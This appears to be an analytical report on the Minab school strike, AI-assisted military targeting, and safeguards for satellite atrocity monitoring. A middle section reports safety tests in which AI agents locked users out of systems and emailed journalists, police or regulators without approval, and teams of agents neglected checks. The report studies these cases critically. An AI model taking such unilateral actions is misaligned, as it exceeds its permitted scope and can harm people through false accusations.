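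An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that nobody had linked this tool to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record, and the planners' images were seven years old, according to the *New York Times*. A satellite had recorded the changes and a person had interpreted them correctly, but the finding never reached the people choosing targets.

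Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings appeared within the platform used to develop targets.

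The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded within two weeks that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

#### Was the AI at fault?

Officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site and compressed timelines. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

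Palantir's position has some support. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, who said that the compound probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. An internet search could have revealed the school, which also appeared in Iranian business listings. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike if anyone had used it to check the list.

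These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have contributed to the deaths without itself mistaking the school for a base, if it passed on an old human mistake to a commander faster than anyone was prepared to check it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies current military practice can speed up that kind of error.

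The sources also have reasons to favour one version. An official might prefer to blame AI rather than the commanders who ignored the warnings, and people close to the AI programmes might prefer to blame the analysts.

The pace of the strikes doesn't fully explain the lack of checking. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but checking each target for half an hour would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people, and much of that work could have been done before the war began. The Pentagon could have found 63 people if it had thought the checks mattered enough, although Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that even in 2017 he could barely fill jobs in targeting. Lawfare argues that the Pentagon had scrapped practices that were meant to prevent this sort of mistake and had begun under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm.

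Disasters like this can also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

#### What nobody has established

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so it is unclear which person or program proposed the school on the day, whether anyone did the optional vetting of the intelligence behind the target, and whether anyone asked for software to compare old and new images of the site.

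The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is also unknown. Maven used it to scan and summarise documents, among other things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He said that its use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. He may be reading the policy correctly, but that is little comfort when a human decision did not save the school.

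Some of this may never become public. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an American military spokesperson saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. The military did have evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, according to an official cited by the Associated Press (2026). But by early July nobody had ordered the standard third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while they were still bombing Iran. Another official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

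### Letting software stop things but not start them

The Minab case suggests that software should have more freedom to block an action than to start one. If a business listing shows that a target is a school, a program could automatically block the strike until a named person clears the target and records why. Experts interviewed by the *Los Angeles Times* proposed a milder version, in which software checks targets against services such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for review. Flagging may not be enough, because commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings.

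An army could exploit automatic holds by listing its barracks as a kindergarten, which would give it some protection, at least until a person checked. This would also make real kindergartens less safe, because reviewers would start to distrust the listings. A hold can still do less harm than a strike, since a reviewer can lift it the next day.

Every claim in a database could also carry an expiry date. A record that a building belongs to the military would lapse after a year, say, unless someone checked it against a new image. At Minab, that would have forced somebody to look at the site about six times between 2019 and the strike. The same rule would help aid agencies, whose lists of clinics and shelters also go out of date. Checking thousands of entries would take a lot of analysts' time, but software can take over the work of comparing new images with old ones.

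### What AI agents have done when nobody approved each step

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. A monitoring agent, for example, might order an image, read it and write to an aid agency on its own. There seem to be no public tests of agents doing exactly this, but tests in other settings are relevant.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which reports the company's safety tests, describes how the model responded to serious wrongdoing by its users. When testers gave it command-line access and told it to take initiative, it frequently locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. In one test, it wrote to American regulators about apparent fraud in a drug trial. Anthropic warned that such actions could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

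*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested several companies' models in staged cases of misconduct. How often agents reported the misconduct to outsiders without permission varied widely between model families. Instructions that nudged the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. Harder tasks lowered it, as did more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so today's rates could be quite different.

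Atrocity monitoring would probably bring out this behaviour, because the system would look for crimes all day, have instructions about protecting civilians, and need an internet connection. The wrongdoing in the staged tests was also real within the scenario, while most of a monitor's alerts could be wrong, as in the earlier example where only 18 of about 118 were correct. An agent that emailed journalists about each alert would make about 100 false accusations a week, with coordinates attached. An armed group could also stage a scene to trigger the agent.

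If a government's own software detected its soldiers killing prisoners, though, an unauthorised email from the agent might be the only way anyone found out. But an agent free to send such emails would also send them when it was mistaken, and it couldn't take them back. It would be better to agree in advance on an outside recipient for these findings, like a court or an inspector, and have the system send them there automatically. Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest that this would also reduce improvised emails, since agents with clearer alternatives contacted outsiders less often.

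Having several agents check each other may not solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents sometimes acted less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as the safety lead and having a coordinator publish a safety specification did.

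To see how much this could matter, suppose that three agents handle a report in turn and each independently catches 80% of false findings. Only 0.8% of false findings get through. If each agent catches only 30% because it leaves the checking to the others, 34% get through. A single agent that is solely responsible and catches 80% would let through 20%, less than the three agents that rely on one another. The study didn't involve satellite images, and the size of the effect in monitoring is unknown, but agents could easily leave the checking to one another at the hand-offs between choosing, interpreting and alerting.

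### Two hundred people in hiding

Suppose that a monitoring system finds 200 people hiding from an armed group. Publishing their position has a 2% chance of bringing help that saves 100 of them, and a 5% chance of guiding an attack that kills 50. The expected effect of publishing is

V = h × S − a × K

where h is the chance of help, S is the number of people the help saves, a is the chance that the publication leads to an attack and K is the number the attack kills. Here V = 0.02 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so publishing costs half a life on average. It breaks even when a × 50 = 2, which means a 4% chance of attack.

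A private alert to one aid agency may have the same chance of bringing help. If it has only a 0.5% chance of leaking to the attackers and leading to the same attack, it saves a net 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 lives on average. The table adds two variations, which are also invented.

| Choice | Chance of help | Chance of causing an attack | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | 2% | 5% | −0.5 |
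| Alert one agency privately | 2% | 0.5% | +1.75 |
| Alert ten agencies, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking | 2% | 4.9% | −0.4 |
| Publish after a week, if waiting cuts both chances | 0.5% | 1% | 0 |

An alert is private only if it goes to few recipients. Sending one to ten agencies is almost as dangerous as publishing it, unless the extra agencies make help more likely.

Publication could still be the better choice if it brings help that a private alert wouldn't. With the attack risk at 5%, publishing is better once its chance of bringing help exceeds 4.25%, a little over twice the original figure. Campaigners would say that publicity often makes that much difference, and they may be right about slow abuses by governments that care about their reputation. At El Fasher, neither publicity nor private briefings brought a rescue.

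#### Why the percentages are guesses

Nobody has the data to tell a 5% risk from a 4% one. Doing that reliably would take the outcomes of about 3,200 comparable releases, and the Satellite Sentinel Project published only 28 reports. Even if a lab had released 70 such locations and no attack had followed, the true risk could still be as high as about 4%, the break-even point in the example.

An attack that follows a release might have happened anyway, so only the added risk counts. If the group in the example already faced a 3% chance of an attack and publication raised it to 5%, the added risk would be 2 percentage points, and publishing would save one life on average. An analyst who used the full 5% would wrongly conclude that publishing would lose half a life on average.

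The chance of help, h, is a little easier to estimate because the analyst can ask the agency whether it has trucks nearby and permission to use the road. If it lacks either, h is close to zero, and publishing anything that adds to the risk can't be worth it.

Giving the risk as a range is more honest than giving a single figure. Suppose analysts can only estimate that publication carries a 2% to 8% chance of attack, and that a private alert carries a tenth of that. On average, publishing would then do anything from saving one life to losing two, while the private alert would save between 1.6 and 1.9. The private alert is the better choice because it saves lives across the whole range, which matters more than doing better at one guessed value.

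The arithmetic also counts a death the watchers cause the same as a death they fail to prevent. Many people would reject that, since the 50 would have been alive without the report. If the lab counts each death it causes as two, publishing breaks even at a 2% chance of attack.

#### Who should set them?

The organisation that publishes shouldn't set the probabilities alone. A lab gets attention and perhaps donations from a dramatic report, while an aid agency that needs government permits has a reason to prefer silence. Because the probabilities are mostly guesses, these incentives can affect them even when both organisations are honest.

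A better group would include someone who knows how the armed group finds people, someone from the area, and someone from the agency that would have to send the trucks. One of them should be able to refuse a release without convincing the others. They could agree on rough ranges for common situations before an emergency, when nobody is thinking about publicity. They could also ask the people in hiding, who would bear nearly all of the risk, but only if contacting them wouldn't expose them. Strict consent is rarely possible, but one message from someone in hiding could be more useful than the rest of the estimate.

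An AI model could help by listing the ways a release might go wrong, or by working out which assumption matters most. It shouldn't supply the final probabilities. A model asked for a percentage will usually give one, and a figure such as 3.7% would look like a measurement to a busy official even though no data supported it.

### What each safeguard prevents and what it costs

**Human approval of releases** can stop a false or dangerous finding from becoming public, but only if the reviewer has the time and information to reject it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that military operators have exceedingly little time to review targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. To do that, they would need to see at least the date of the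 newest image and the best reason to think the finding is wrong.

Human review takes staff time and delays action by some hours. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each of 118 alerts a week would need about 39 hours, or one full-time job. Organisations can test whether the reviewer is checking alerts properly by including some they know to be false. If the reviewer approves all of them, the review is causing delay without making anyone safer.

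Delaying the release of monitoring information protects people on the move much better than people who can't leave their hiding place, and it can make help arrive too late. Delay has almost no downside if the information is meant as evidence for a trial.

**Coarser locations** make an attacker search. If a report names only a square 10 kilometres on each side, a patrol on foot that can search 5 square kilometres a day would need up to 20 days to cover it. A drone that sees a strip 500 metres wide and flies at 50 kilometres an hour would need about four hours. This protects people much better against a militia without drones, and it fails if the square contains only one forest where people could hide. Aid workers would also have to search the same area, so they would need the exact position through a private channel.

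**Private warning** keeps the information from most attackers, and in the invented example it is the only choice that helps. But the recipients can ignore it without embarrassment, and hackers can steal it, as they stole the Red Cross's records. A reasonable compromise is for the lab to set a deadline when it sends the warning, after which it will reconsider publishing a version without the location, to keep some pressure on the recipients.

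**Testing against a hostile reader** means giving the draft to somebody who plays the attacker and tries to find the people it describes, using any public information. This is the best way to catch combinations like the camp map, the food schedule and the health survey. An AI model can do much of this quickly, which makes the test affordable even for a small group, but attackers can use one too. The tester will lack some local knowledge, so a failed search doesn't prove that the release is safe. The draft should stay on a system the organisation controls.

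**Short retention** of images limits what a thief, a new government or a later employer can take. But it can harm survivors, who may need the evidence for a trial decades later. An organisation could delete its working files after a few months and send selected evidence to an archive that it can't open on its own. The archive would then be the main target for theft, so it should hold only what a court is likely to need.

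**Logs** record what the system looked at, what it concluded, who approved the release and which software version they used. They don't prevent the first mistake, but without them nobody can find its cause, as the American military's "no way of knowing" shows. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent harm to civilians. Because a log of searches for hidden people also shows where they might be, the organisation should store the coordinates separately, encrypt them and delete them earlier than the rest. Someone outside the organisation also has to be able to read the log, or it will stay inside, as the Minab investigation had stayed with Central Command since April.

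**An end date** stops monitoring from continuing just because the cameras are already there. A system set up to plan water deliveries would shut down after, say, six months unless someone made a new case for keeping it. End dates would be most useful in camps and at borders, where emergency tools can easily become permanent. In a war, however, an end date could shut off a warning system in the week before an attack. Sirens and similar warning systems should therefore renew by default, with an annual review to decide whether to stop them.

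**A complaints process** lets people correct a finding that only they know is wrong, such as a report that fighters are using their school. They must be able to complain in a language they speak, without revealing where they are, to a named person who has to answer. A government could abuse the process by filing a complaint against every picture of a burned village, so someone has to check each complaint before removing anything. During that check, a serious complaint about a group in hiding should block new releases.

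The analyst's 2019 note was in effect a complaint about the military's record of the Minab site. Although the analyst was an insider with access to official tools, the note never reached anyone who could change the target list. A displaced family in Darfur would need a much better way to challenge a record.
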